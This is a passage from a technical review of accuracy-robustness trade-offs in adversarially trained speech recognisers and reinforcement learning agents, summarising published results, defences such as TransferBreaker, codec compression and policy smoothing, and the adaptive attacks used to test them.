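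Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) tested an attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*. They adversarially trained a network on TED-LIUM v2, more than 200 hours of recorded talks, and reported a word error rate of 16.5% on ordinary test speech, compared with 18.3% for a standard network. The 18.3% figure also involved a separate language model that helps choose likely words, whereas the 16.5% figure didn't. With the same decoding for both networks, the gap was 2.1 points without the language model and 1.7 with it. This is still weak evidence that adversarial training improved accuracy, because the standard network had 50 million parameters and theirs had 14 million, and they give no result for the smaller network without adversarial training.

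The adversarially trained networks were not very robust either. Under a one-step attack on the acoustic features, the standard network had a word error rate of about 90%, and the adversarially trained ones had rates of at least 56.8%. An attack with more steps would probably have caused more errors.

### Training on ordinary noise

Adding everyday noise to the training data takes much less computation than generating attacks. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested whether it protects recognisers against adversarial attacks. They trained four types of recogniser on 100 hours of audiobooks in three ways: with unaltered audio, with slightly altered speed, and with altered speed, background noise and echo. Two of the four are seq2seq models that differ mainly in vocabulary and language model. They then ran a targeted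 white-box attack on 300 recordings per model.

| Model | Clean error, unchanged audio | Clean error, speed | Clean error, speed, noise and echo | Attack success, unchanged audio → speed, noise and echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 3.11% | 2.84% | 2.95% | 100% → 100% |
| Seq2seq 1 | 8.18% | 8.06% | 8.57% | 88.3% → 74.0% |
| Seq2seq 2 | 9.23% | 8.18% | 10.01% | 98.3% → 96.0% |
| Transformer | 9.90% | 9.29% | 8.51% | 100% → 100% |

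Changing the audio's speed alone lowered error on clean audio in all four models, so the effect of adding noise and echo is better measured against speed-altered audio than against unchanged audio. By that comparison, adding noise and echo raised clean error in three models and lowered it in the transformer.

Only the two seq2seq models became harder to attack, and they also had the largest rises in clean error. They improved most on noisy speech too, by 8.0 and 6.7 points relative to unchanged audio. This looks like a small trade-off, although 300 recordings are too few to measure differences of half a point reliably. Pizzi and colleagues recommend routine noise augmentation because it helped some models and never made one much easier to attack. But the attack still succeeded at least 74% of the time, so we can learn little from these results about the accuracy of a strongly robust recogniser.

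### Losses in large pretrained models

Organisations often fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the new version private. An attacker can still compute noise on the public model and play it to the private one. Nafez and colleagues found that this transfer attack raised the average word error rate of ordinary fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%.

They fine-tuned four models on about 30 hours of speech in each of three languages. Standard adversarial fine-tuning attacks the current version of the model throughout training. Their own method, TransferBreaker, draws half of its attacks from the unchanged public model and half from a mixture of the public and current models' gradients. It also penalises the distance between the model's internal representation of an attacked recording, h_t, and the public model's representation of the original, h_b:

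$$L(f(x),y)+4\,L(f(x+\delta),y)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here f is the model in training and d is the number of values in the representation.

Standard adversarial fine-tuning lowered the average error rate under the transfer attack to 42.8% but raised the average on clean speech to 20.3%. TransferBreaker had lower error rates on both, at 27.8% under attack and 18.9% on clean speech. Individual results varied widely around these averages. Each cell below gives the clean word error rate after ordinary fine-tuning, standard adversarial fine-tuning and TransferBreaker, in that order.

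| Model | Polish | Portuguese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 9.6% → 12.9% / 12.0% | 12.5% → 16.1% / 15.1% | 24.7% → 28.1% / 26.2% |
| wav2vec2 | 12.2% → 17.3% / 16.8% | 19.8% → 26.4% / 23.9% | 22.9% → 28.2% / 26.4% |
| MMS | 8.9% → 12.4% / 10.7% | 14.2% → 18.2% / 16.4% | 24.7% → 31.0% / 28.5% |
| Whisper Large V3 Turbo | 9.6% → 10.8% / 11.8% | 12.6% → 12.9% / 12.7% | 24.9% → 28.8% / 26.3% |

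Both methods raised error on clean audio in all twelve cases. In Portuguese, standard adversarial fine-tuning produced both its smallest increase, 0.3 points for Whisper Turbo, and its largest, 6.6 points for wav2vec2. TransferBreaker's increases ranged from 0.1 points for Whisper Turbo in Portuguese to 4.6 points for wav2vec2 in Polish.

All the robust models were more accurate than the public models they started from, which had an average clean error of 24.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this error by 8.1 points. Standard adversarial fine-tuning lost nearly half of that improvement, and TransferBreaker lost almost a third.

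The 27.8% figure applies only to an attacker who relies on the public model. Nafez and colleagues also computed attacks using the private models' own gradients, for Whisper-medium and wav2vec2, each in Polish and Portuguese. The table shows the average of those four cases. "Public-model attacks only" means training on noise computed against the fixed public model, without TransferBreaker's other parts.

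| Fine-tuning | Rise in clean error | Error under transfer attack | Error under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-model attacks only | 2.6 points | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 4.7 points | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| TransferBreaker | 3.4 points | 25.9% | 57.8% |

Training only on public-model attacks, a narrower set of perturbations, reduced accuracy on clean audio the least and protected best against those attacks, but it protected least against a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model. TransferBreaker matched standard adversarial fine-tuning under the white-box attack with 1.2 points less error on clean audio, so part of the standard method's loss in accuracy was avoidable.

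Even so, the best of these models got more than half the words wrong under a white-box attack. Nobody has shown how accurate a recogniser would be on clean speech if it could withstand such attacks well.

An attacker without access to the private model can also do more damage than the transfer results suggest. Nafez and colleagues trained an imitation of the private model by using TransferBreaker on a different set of recordings. Attacks designed against the imitation raised the private model's average error to 43.1%. In the corresponding test, a model with standard adversarial fine-tuning had an average error of 45.0%, so TransferBreaker's large advantage mostly disappears when the attacker knows the method.

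### Why the early gains became losses

The type of recording explains much of the reversal. Nafez and colleagues tested their Polish models on speech with other voices talking in the background and on speech compressed as it would be in a mobile phone call. Each cell shows the word error rate after ordinary fine-tuning, then after TransferBreaker.

| Model | Original recordings | Babble | Phone compression |
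|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 9.6% → 12.0% | 12.9% → 13.2% | 17.8% → 15.6% |
| wav2vec2 | 12.2% → 16.8% | 22.6% → 20.7% | 29.1% → 25.1% |
| MMS | 8.9% → 10.7% | 15.6% → 14.1% | 20.1% → 17.2% |

TransferBreaker was less accurate on the original recordings but more accurate on five of the six degraded sets. It would have appeared to improve accuracy on unattacked speech if the test had been mostly degraded speech, as Aurora-4 is. Sun and colleagues would have reported a loss if they had tested only quiet speech. The TED talks that Kürzinger and colleagues used are also noisy and reverberant, so a gain there would fit this pattern.

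The amount of adversarial training also differed greatly. Kürzinger and colleagues added altered speech to only 5% of training batches, and only in the second half of training. Nafez and colleagues gave the loss on attacked recordings four times the weight of the loss on clean ones. In TransferBreaker, they also tried weights of 2 and 6. With weights of 2, 4 and 6, clean error for Whisper-medium in Polish was 11.5%, 12.0% and 13.2%, while error under the transfer attack was 25.9%, 24.2% and 24.8%. Raising the weight from 4 to 6 therefore increased clean error without adding robustness. Even with a weight of 2, clean error was 1.9 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, so a lower weight would reduce the loss of accuracy but might not remove it. No experiment has compared one-step and multi-step training attacks on the same recogniser, which would show how much the attack's strength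 matters.

Starting accuracy does not explain the difference well. The early networks had average error rates of 11% and 18%, well within the range of Nafez and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned models. Across the twelve cases, error on clean audio had a weak tendency to rise more where it began higher. If accurate models lost more because they had less room to improve, it should have risen most where it began lowest.

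Extending standard adversarial fine-tuning from four to eight passes through the Polish data lowered error on clean audio only slightly, from 12.9% to 12.5% for Whisper-medium and from 17.3% to 17.0% for wav2vec2. Ordinary fine-tuning had reached 9.6% and 12.2%, respectively, in four passes.

A shortage of transcribed speech doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because the loss was not largest in the languages with the least data. TransferBreaker raised Whisper-medium's clean error by 1.8 points with about 2.5 hours of Finnish and by 1.4 with 2.3 hours of Vietnamese, compared with 2.4, 2.6 and 1.5 points with 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The languages also differ, and a model trained on less data changes less from the public version, so this comparison is weak evidence. Training on different amounts of data in one language would be a better test.

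The choice of model mattered more than any of these. With standard adversarial fine-tuning, the average rise was 1.8 points for Whisper Turbo, 3.4 for Whisper-medium, 4.6 for MMS and 5.7 for wav2vec2. Size alone doesn't explain this order, since MMS is slightly larger than either Whisper model. Both Whisper models take a spectrogram and predict each token from the previous ones, while MMS and wav2vec2 take the raw waveform and use CTC. Whisper may lose less because the surrounding words help it recover from unclear sounds, but the four models differ in too many ways to establish that.

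### Defences applied at recognition time

Some defences change the audio before it reaches the recogniser, or change how the recogniser runs, instead of training it to resist attacks. Several barely affect the error rate on clean audio, but the evidence that they make recognisers robust is much weaker.

In *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021) removed the parts of the signal that change fastest, where adversarial noise is often concentrated. One version filtered out frequencies above about 7 kHz from recordings that extend to 8 kHz. Another, slow feature analysis, combined neighbouring audio samples into the signal that varies most slowly. They trained small recognisers of spoken digits on audio processed in the same way.

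The filter barely changed clean error, which rose from 0.79% to 0.80%. Under a targeted attack, it raised the error relative to the attacker's chosen digits from 10.5% to 44.3%. Using both methods raised that figure to 94.1% but also raised clean error from 0.79% to 2.21%. Pizarro and colleagues left attacks designed around the defence to future work, and an attacker who knew about the filter could keep the noise below 7 kHz.

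Nafez and colleagues tested two ways of cleaning audio before Whisper-medium transcribes it. A standard speech denoiser raised error on clean speech from 9.6% to 10.9% in Polish and from 12.5% to 14.2% in Portuguese, and error under the transfer attack was still 64.2% and 62.5%. Diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to reconstruct the speech, lowered error under attack to 51.8% and 54.4% but more than doubled error on clean speech, to 23.1% and 29.4%. TransferBreaker had lower error than purification on both clean and attacked speech in both languages.

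Audio compression can also remove adversarial noise, because it discards detail. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compared MP3 and Opus with neural codecs, which encode sound as a series of entries from learned codebooks. More codebooks preserve more detail. The table gives word error rates under an attack designed without accounting for the compression.

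| Compression | Whisper-base | wav2vec2-base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Without an attack or compression, the error rates were 5.25% and 3.94%. With MP3 or Opus, wav2vec2 had a higher error rate than it had under attack with no defence. The neural codecs did far better. With Mimi, wav2vec2's error rate was only 5.2% even under attack, so Mimi probably raised its error rate on clean audio by no more than about 1.2 points.

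With this attack, an intermediate number of codebooks often worked best. But the advantage depended on the attacker not taking the codec into account. A codec replaces each value with the nearest codebook entry, so a tiny change to the audio usually leaves the output the same and gives the attacker no gradient. Prescott and colleagues replaced this choice with a weighted average during the attack:

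$$\tilde Q(r)=\sum_j w_j e_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|r-e_k\|^2/\tau)}$$

If the value r is 0.4 and the codebook entries e_j are 0 and 1, the codec always outputs 0. With τ = 1, the weighted average is 0.45 and changes smoothly with r, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. As τ shrinks, the average approaches the codec's real output. The attack using this average produced much higher error rates with few or moderate numbers of codebooks and largely removed the apparent best setting. A more common adaptive attack, which computes gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged, had made the codecs look much safer. Under that attack, at five times the earlier noise limit, Whisper's error with any of the three neural codecs was only about 7%.

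The defence with the smallest loss of accuracy changes only the numerical precision of the recogniser's calculations. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) randomly chose one of three number formats each time the model ran. Adversarial noise computed for one format often fails in another because it depends on very small numerical differences. On English audiobooks without adversarial noise, the error rate changed by at most 0.02 percentage points in ten of twelve models. In the other two, both seq2seq models, it rose from 2.80% to 3.03% and from 2.92% to 3.84%.

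The added robustness, which Pizarro and colleagues describe as free, is limited. A standard targeted attack still produced the attacker's exact phrase 34% to 73% of the time. When the attacker optimised the noise for all three formats together, every attack succeeded.

Comparing the transcripts from the three formats can also help detect an attack, since ordinary speech gives nearly the same transcript in each. Pizarro and colleagues combined precision changes with a detector that measures the recogniser's uncertainty. Adaptive attacks could still evade the strongest combination, but they needed enough noise to lower the signal-to-noise ratio from 17–19 decibels to between −0.5 and 3.6, where the noise has about 44% to 112% of the speech's power. A detector makes a recogniser less useful on ordinary speech when it wrongly rejects recordings. The share it rejects depends on the alarm threshold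 its operator sets, and Pizarro and colleagues report only a measure that averages over all thresholds.

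## Reinforcement learning: simulated tasks and robots

Researchers first tried to make reinforcement learning agents robust by copying adversarial training from image classification, but some of these agents barely learned at all. Later methods work much better. When nobody attacks them, many agents trained with these methods get about as much total reward as ordinary agents, and some get more, but one got only half as much.

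Most of the evidence comes from two groups of simulated tasks. In Atari video games, the agent sees the screen and picks from a short list of moves. The attacker may usually change each pixel by 1/255. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the agent observes a list of positions and speeds and drives the joints of a simulated body, such as the one-legged Hopper or the four-legged Ant. The attacker may usually shift each normalised number by 0.05 to 0.15.

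### Why attacked training data can stop learning

The simplest approach is to attack the agent's observations during training. Behzadan and Munir tried this on several Atari games in 2017, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the agents struggled to adapt to the attacks. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the method raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks on half the frames. Natural return fell from 21.0 to 10.1 in Pong, from 34.0 to 25.4 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 1,126 in BankHeist. The agents were no more robust to a ten-step PGD attack, under which return stayed at the minimum in Pong and Freeway and fell from 56 to 9 in BankHeist.

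The results were worse in MuJoCo with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. Attacking half the steps lowered Hopper's natural return from 3,168 to 174, and attacking every step lowered it to 6. The natural return of the two-legged Walker2d fell from 4,620 to below zero in both cases.

A reinforcement learning agent has to find its own good examples, and an attack during training can prevent that. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because an altered picture of a cat keeps its label and the classifier's output doesn't affect which picture comes next. Suppose an agent must make 50 correct decisions in a row to get its first reward, and gets each one right with a probability of 0.98. It succeeds in 36% of attempts. If an attacker lowers that probability to 0.5 on half of the steps, the agent succeeds about once in 56 million attempts, so it almost never gets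 a reward to learn from.

Q-learning has a further difficulty because it trains its value estimate for the current state on its estimate for the next one. If the training data contain a false observation of the next state, the error can spread backwards through the agent's other estimates.

Naive adversarial training doesn't always cause a collapse. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tried a similar method with PPO on four MuJoCo tasks, and the agents lost between 9% (Walker2d) and 39% (Ant) of their natural return. The total failures of 2020 may therefore be partly due to the particular attack used. It chose the observation to which the agent assigned the lowest value, and the 2020 paper explains that such an observation need not lead to a bad action.

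### Smoothing the policy

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues instead let the agent act on true observations and added their penalty on shifts in its behaviour to the ordinary training loss. For each state the agent visits, the algorithm searches for the allowed observation that causes the largest shift. The attack is used only to compute the penalty, so it can't prevent the agent from reaching rewards.

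In MuJoCo, PPO draws each action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ. The penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Suppose a joint has a mean force of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the worst allowed observation moves the mean to 0.8. The penalty is ½(0.3/0.2)² = 1.125. If training reduces the shift from 0.3 to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.125.

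For DQN, which is Q-learning with a deep network, the penalty compares the estimated values of actions:

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

Here a* is the agent's preferred action for the true observation, and c is a small positive constant. If the agent values a* at 5.0 and another action at 5.3 under the worst false observation, the penalty is 0.3. Once the value of a* exceeds that of every other action by more than c, even under the worst false observation, the penalty stops changing and training no longer widens the gap.

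An ordinary gradient search for the worst observation fails with PPO because the penalty has its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so the gradient there gives no direction. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or computed an upper bound over the whole perturbation set, as in certified training.

Natural return often stayed high and sometimes rose. For the simulated Humanoid, whose observations contain 376 numbers, smoothing with the noisy search raised natural return from 5,271 to 6,624 and return under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per task and found that most of the smoothed agents were more robust than the ordinary agents.

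The version with upper bounds can also prove that no allowed attack changes an action. In one set of Atari agents, this held for every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The guarantee in Freeway came with a drop in natural return from 34.0 to 30.0.

Too strong a penalty lowers natural return. In the 2021 tests, the most heavily smoothed Hopper agent scored 1,436, compared with 3,705 for a more lightly smoothed one.

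### Training against a learned attacker

A policy can be easy to exploit even if its network is smooth. The 2021 paper illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a goal in a small grid while avoiding traps. The agent stores its values in an exact table, so there are no network errors. An attacker can still lead it into a trap repeatedly by shifting the agent's apparent position by one cell. Memory helps here, as in the three-state example, and a policy that uses past observations and actions almost eliminates the damage.

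Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the agent and an attacking network in turn, a method they call ATLA:

1. Hold the attacker fixed, let the agent play with the false observations it produces, and update the agent to earn more.
2. Hold the agent fixed and update the attacker to reduce what the agent earns.
3. Repeat.

With θ for the agent's weights and φ for the attacker's, the aim is

$$\max_\theta\min_\phi\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad \hat s_t=\Pi_{B(s_t)}(s_t+\Delta_t),\quad \Delta_t\sim\nu_\phi(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

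The attacker proposes a shift Δ, and Π cuts it back to the allowed size. Unlike in naive adversarial training, the attacker plans over the whole episode. It also starts untrained, which may give the agent time to learn before the attacks become severe.

Agents without memory still lost natural return in all four tasks, by 14% in Ant, 19% in Hopper, 24% in HalfCheetah and 30% in Walker2d. For agents with memory, which used an LSTM network, whether robustness lowered natural return depends on the baseline. Compared with an ordinary LSTM agent, ATLA raised natural return from 3,060 to 3,487 in Hopper, from 2,785 to 3,920 in Walker2d and from 5,609 to 5,766 in HalfCheetah, and lowered it slightly in Ant. But in Walker2d and HalfCheetah, an ordinary agent without memory had a higher natural return than either LSTM agent, so choosing the robust agent in those tasks still means accepting a lower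 return.

### Worst-case values and maximum errors

Two other methods use the values an agent could assign to its actions under attack. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues (2021), computes the range of values each action could take under any allowed observation, and during training it penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and the others. If the chosen action's value lies between 4 and 6 and another's between 3 and 5, an attacker might be able to make the other action score higher.

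WocaR, by Liang and colleagues (2022), estimates the agent's reward in the worst case and combines this with the ordinary training target. It also includes a smoothing penalty. Unlike smoothing alone, the worst-case estimate reflects how much a mistake matters.

The maximum-error method of Li and colleagues follows from their argument that a small average error can hide large errors in a few places. For Q-learning, the loss on a batch of experiences is

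$$\sum_i \alpha_i e_i,\qquad e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Big|,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(e_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j\exp(e_j/\lambda)}$$

where Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network. If two experiences have errors of 1 and 3, then with λ = 1 their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the loss is 2.76 instead of the plain average of 2. A smaller λ brings the loss closer to the maximum.

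λ affects natural return as well as robustness. In RoadRunner, natural return was 49,500 with λ = 1, 40,890 with equal weights, and 25,160 when training used only the largest error in each batch. Li and colleagues attribute the lowest return to wasted data, since the agent then learns from one experience at a time.

The 2025 extension adapts the method to PPO, which normally makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The new loss does this for the observation that would most weaken the improvement, and gives more weight to experiences where the weakening is greatest.

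### Where natural return rose and fell

The table gives natural return, then return under the strongest reported attack. An upward arrow means natural return was higher than the ordinary agent's in the same tests, and a downward arrow means it was lower. Differences below 1% have no arrow. "Attacked observations" refers to the naive method.

| Tests | Training | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
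|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ordinary | – | – | 3,167 ± 542 / 636 ± 9 | 7,117 ± 98 / −660 ± 218 |
| 2021 | Attacked observations | – | – | ↓ 2,755 ± 582 / 291 ± 7 | ↓ 5,241 ± 1,162 / 447 ± 192 |
| 2021 | Smoothing | – | – | ↑ 3,705 ± 2 / 1,076 ± 791 | ↓ 3,632 ± 20 / 3,028 ± 23 |
| 2021 | ATLA, no memory | – | – | ↓ 2,559 ± 958 / 976 ± 40 | ↓ 5,417 ± 49 / 2,170 ± 2,097 |
| 2021 | ATLA, memory and smoothing | – | – | ↑ 3,291 ± 600 / 1,772 ± 802 | ↓ 6,157 ± 852 / 4,806 ± 603 |
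| 2024–25 | Ordinary | 1,317 ± 4 / 0 ± 0 | 41,492 ± 903 / 0 ± 0 | 3,081 / 79 | 5,048 / −213 |
| 2024–25 | Smoothing | ↓ 1,236 ± 1 / 1,232 ± 3 | ↑ 46,372 ± 882 / 44,960 ± 1,152 | ↑ 3,518 / 1,286 | ↓ 4,780 / 1,443 |
| 2024–25 | RADIAL | ↑ 1,342 ± 4 / 1,342 ± 4 | ↑ 46,224 / 45,990 | ↑ 3,254 / 993 | ↓ 4,739 / 1,327 |
| 2024–25 | WocaR | 1,315 ± 6 / 1,312 ± 6 | ↑ 43,686 / 45,636 | ↑ 3,629 / 1,171 | ↓ 4,723 / 2,270 |
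| 2024–25 | Maximum error | ↑ 1,350 ± 3 / 1,347 ± 4 | ↑ 49,398 / 47,526 | ↑ 3,711 / 1,652 | 5,053 / 4,860 |

All figures are averages over 50 episodes, but the studies report spread differently. For the 2021 tests, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and report the agent with median robustness, along with the standard deviation across its episodes. For the Atari games, Li and colleagues give the standard error of one agent's average, which is about a seventh of the standard deviation. Neither measure of spread shows how much the result would change with another training run. The 2025 results for Hopper and HalfCheetah are medians of 17 agents, without a spread.

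Natural return rose in 12 of the 24 comparisons, fell in 10 and barely changed in two. Whether it rose or fell depended more on the task than on the method. All four robust agents beat the ordinary one in RoadRunner, but seven of the eight did worse than the ordinary one in HalfCheetah.

Some of the gains in Atari may come from longer training. The ordinary agent trained for 6 million steps, and the robust agents started from that agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps. In a separate test on RoadRunner, an agent trained on ordinary average error earned 43,795 ± 1,066, compared with 49,500 ± 2,106 for the maximum-error agent. If both agents had the same extra training, that training explains only part of the gain.

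The method used to find the worst observation also affects natural return. When the smoothing method used PGD instead of an upper bound, natural return in RoadRunner fell to 33,380, a fifth below the ordinary agent's, and return under attack was 20,482. The PGD agent was less robust than the upper-bound agent and also had a lower natural return, so robustness alone can't explain the loss.

In HalfCheetah, whether the maximum-error agent performs worse depends on which ordinary agent it is compared with. It matched the ordinary agent in the 2025 tests, but that agent scored only 5,048, compared with 7,117 for the ordinary agent of 2021. The maximum-error agent's score is 29% below the 2021 figure. The two sets of tests may differ in other ways, so this gap isn't a reliable measure of the loss, but it weakens the claim that there was no loss.

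One reason for the gains in Hopper may be that ordinary agents are erratic. In the 2021 tests, the standard deviation of the return was 542 for the ordinary agent and 2 for the smoothed one. A Hopper episode ends when the body falls over, so an agent that falls less often earns more. HalfCheetah episodes don't end early, and the reward is mainly for speed, which may require quick reactions that smoothing suppresses. Ant fits this explanation less well, because its ordinary agent was also erratic, yet smoothing lowered its natural return from 5,687 to 4,292.

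The size of the budget is another possible reason. The attacker could shift observations by 0.15 in Ant and HalfCheetah, but only by 0.075 in Hopper and 0.05 in Walker2d. Smoothing lowered natural return substantially in the two tasks with the larger budget, but not in the other two. Training the same agents at several budgets would show whether the task or the budget was responsible.

Weak attacks can make these agents look more robust than they are. In the 2020 tests, an undefended Walker2d agent with a natural return of 4,620 still earned at least 4,469 under three of the five attacks, including the critic attack, which had been standard in earlier work. The Robust Sarsa attack, which learns how much each action is worth to the agent and then steers it towards bad ones, lowered its return to 914. In the 2025 tests, a smoothed Walker2d agent earned 3,356 under a learned attacker but 997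 under PA-AD, which learns a direction for the attack and uses gradients to carry it out. The maximum-error agent, with a natural return of 4,755, still earned 4,303 under its worst attack, but a future attack might lower that too.

### Attacks that keep the task solvable

A fixed attack budget can be harmless in one state and ruinous in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent that loses nearly all its information on open ground can recover later, but the same attack on the bridge may make crossing impossible for any policy. If the agent has no other route, it learns nothing useful from training against that attack.

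Their attacks therefore become weaker where the agent is vulnerable. An attack ξ preserves a fraction α of the reward if the best policy against it can still earn

$$Q_{\xi}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q_{\text{normal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

where Q_normal is the best achievable return without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable under the strongest one. If these are 100 and 0 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 60 within reach.

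The value of α sets how much natural return the agent should give up for safety. The delivery robot described earlier gets a return of 100 from its quick route over a bridge and 90 from its detour. Under the strongest attack, the bridge returns nothing and the detour still returns 90. With α = 0.6, the bridge is worth 60, so the agent should take the detour. With α = 0.95, the bridge is worth 95, so the agent should cross it. The two routes are worth the same at α = 0.9. A high α protects natural return partly by keeping the agent on a route that a stronger attacker could exploit.

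Nobody knows the best achievable returns in a complex task, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. A network predicts the reward a slowly updated copy of the agent would get at each attack strength. At each step, the algorithm checks 40 strengths and finds the largest that preserves enough reward. It then draws a strength at random, mostly below that limit but occasionally above it, so that the network also learns about strong attacks. Because the returns are estimated, the solvability condition is no longer guaranteed.

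Reward-preserving attacks were tested on HalfCheetah by fine-tuning an existing agent for 30 million steps. Agents trained with a constant attack strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Training with random strengths protected agents against a wider range of attack strengths. Training with reward-preserving attacks at α = 0.6 gave higher returns than either approach at every attack strength tested, and better preserved the return without an attack.

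This suggests that some of the loss in earlier methods came from attacks that were too strong in critical states. But the evidence is limited to three training runs on one task. The main comparison also tests agents with the same one-step gradient attack they trained against. A learned attacker could find weaknesses that this attack misses, as one did with the smoothed agents.

### Disturbed actions and altered physics

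An agent can be robust to false observations without being robust to disturbed actions. An agent that always does the same thing is unaffected by false observations, but an attacker who alters its movements can still make it fail. When only its movements are disturbed, an agent still sees the true state and can correct its course at the next step.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, study an attacker who adds a small change δ to each action. They train one value estimate, Q, for ordinary conditions and another, Q_adv, for the worst disturbances, and then choose the policy μ to maximise a weighted sum:

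$$\max_\mu\;\mathbb E_s\big[\omega\,Q(s,\mu(s))+(1-\omega)\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\mu(s)+\delta)\big]$$

The gradients for ordinary return and robustness can conflict. When they do, the algorithm removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For example, if the return gradient is (1, 0) and the robustness gradient is (−0.5, 1), the first becomes (0.8, 0.4), which no longer opposes the second. Nie and colleagues report better resistance to disturbed actions without a loss of ordinary performance. A conflict at one training step therefore does not necessarily lead to a trade-off in the finished agent.

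Other studies alter the simulated physics, such as the mass of a limb or the friction of the floor. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pinto and colleagues (2017) found that training against an opponent that pushes on the simulated body improved both ordinary performance and resistance to such changes. That result is encouraging for robots that must cope with unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show that robots can become robust to false observations without losing ordinary performance.

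### Sensitivity in other directions

Korkmaz (2023) questioned whether robustly trained Atari agents are robust in a useful sense. According to Li and colleagues' summary, even leading robust agents, including those trained with smoothing and RADIAL, remained sensitive to changes in directions that don't depend on the agent's policy. An attacker could therefore disrupt an agent without computing an attack against its network.

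Certificates partly address this concern. They covered every action of the smoothed agents in Pong and Freeway, so no change within 1/255 per pixel could alter what those agents did, though larger changes might. Certificates give less assurance in games such as RoadRunner, where they covered fewer actions.

Robustness also extends somewhat beyond the training budget. Li and colleagues trained agents with a budget of 1/255 and attacked them with PGD at 5/255. In BankHeist, the maximum-error agent earned 1,191 under attack, compared with 1,350 without it. In RoadRunner, however, its return fell from 49,398 to 15,592, and the smoothed agent's fell from 46,372 to 3,074. RADIAL did better than both in RoadRunner, with 23,248 under attack.

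These tests don't fully answer Korkmaz, because they make the same kind of attack larger instead of trying different kinds of change. A slight camera movement can alter many pixels by far more than 5/255 without changing what the agent should do. The good natural returns in the table therefore show that agents can resist very small pixel changes and still perform well when not attacked. They give little indication of how much natural return agents would lose by resisting every change that leaves the right action the same.

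### Robots that learn from examples

The most pessimistic results come from work on robots. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argue that adversarial training tends to give neural controllers three kinds of error: transient errors, which are brief (a car might jerk once); systematic errors, which persist as a bias (it might drift steadily to one side); and conditional errors, which appear only in certain circumstances (it might steer badly only in a particular kind of bend).

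Such errors can do serious harm even when they barely change average accuracy. Suppose a robot makes 10 decisions per second on a ten-minute trip, or 6,000 decisions, and any serious mistake causes a crash. If the chance of a serious mistake per decision rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, accuracy falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. But if mistakes are independent, the chance of a crash during the trip rises from about 6% to 45%.

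Whether robustness is worth this loss depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an attack always makes the ordinary robot crash but makes the robust one crash only half the time. The robust robot is then safer overall only if attackers target more than about 44% of trips. For a robot that is rarely attacked, adversarial training would cause more crashes than it prevents.

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2023) tested newer robust training methods on autonomous driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. These methods improved the trade-off, but the harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

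These results are consistent with the gains in Atari and MuJoCo, because the robots learn differently. The driving network learns by imitation, from camera images paired with a human driver's steering, and gesture recognition is ordinary classification. Neither system learns by trial and error from rewards, so both are more like the image classifiers that lose accuracy under adversarial training. Like the language-model agents that copied recorded actions, an imitating network gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes during training and can learn to correct them.

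## Comparing models that already exist

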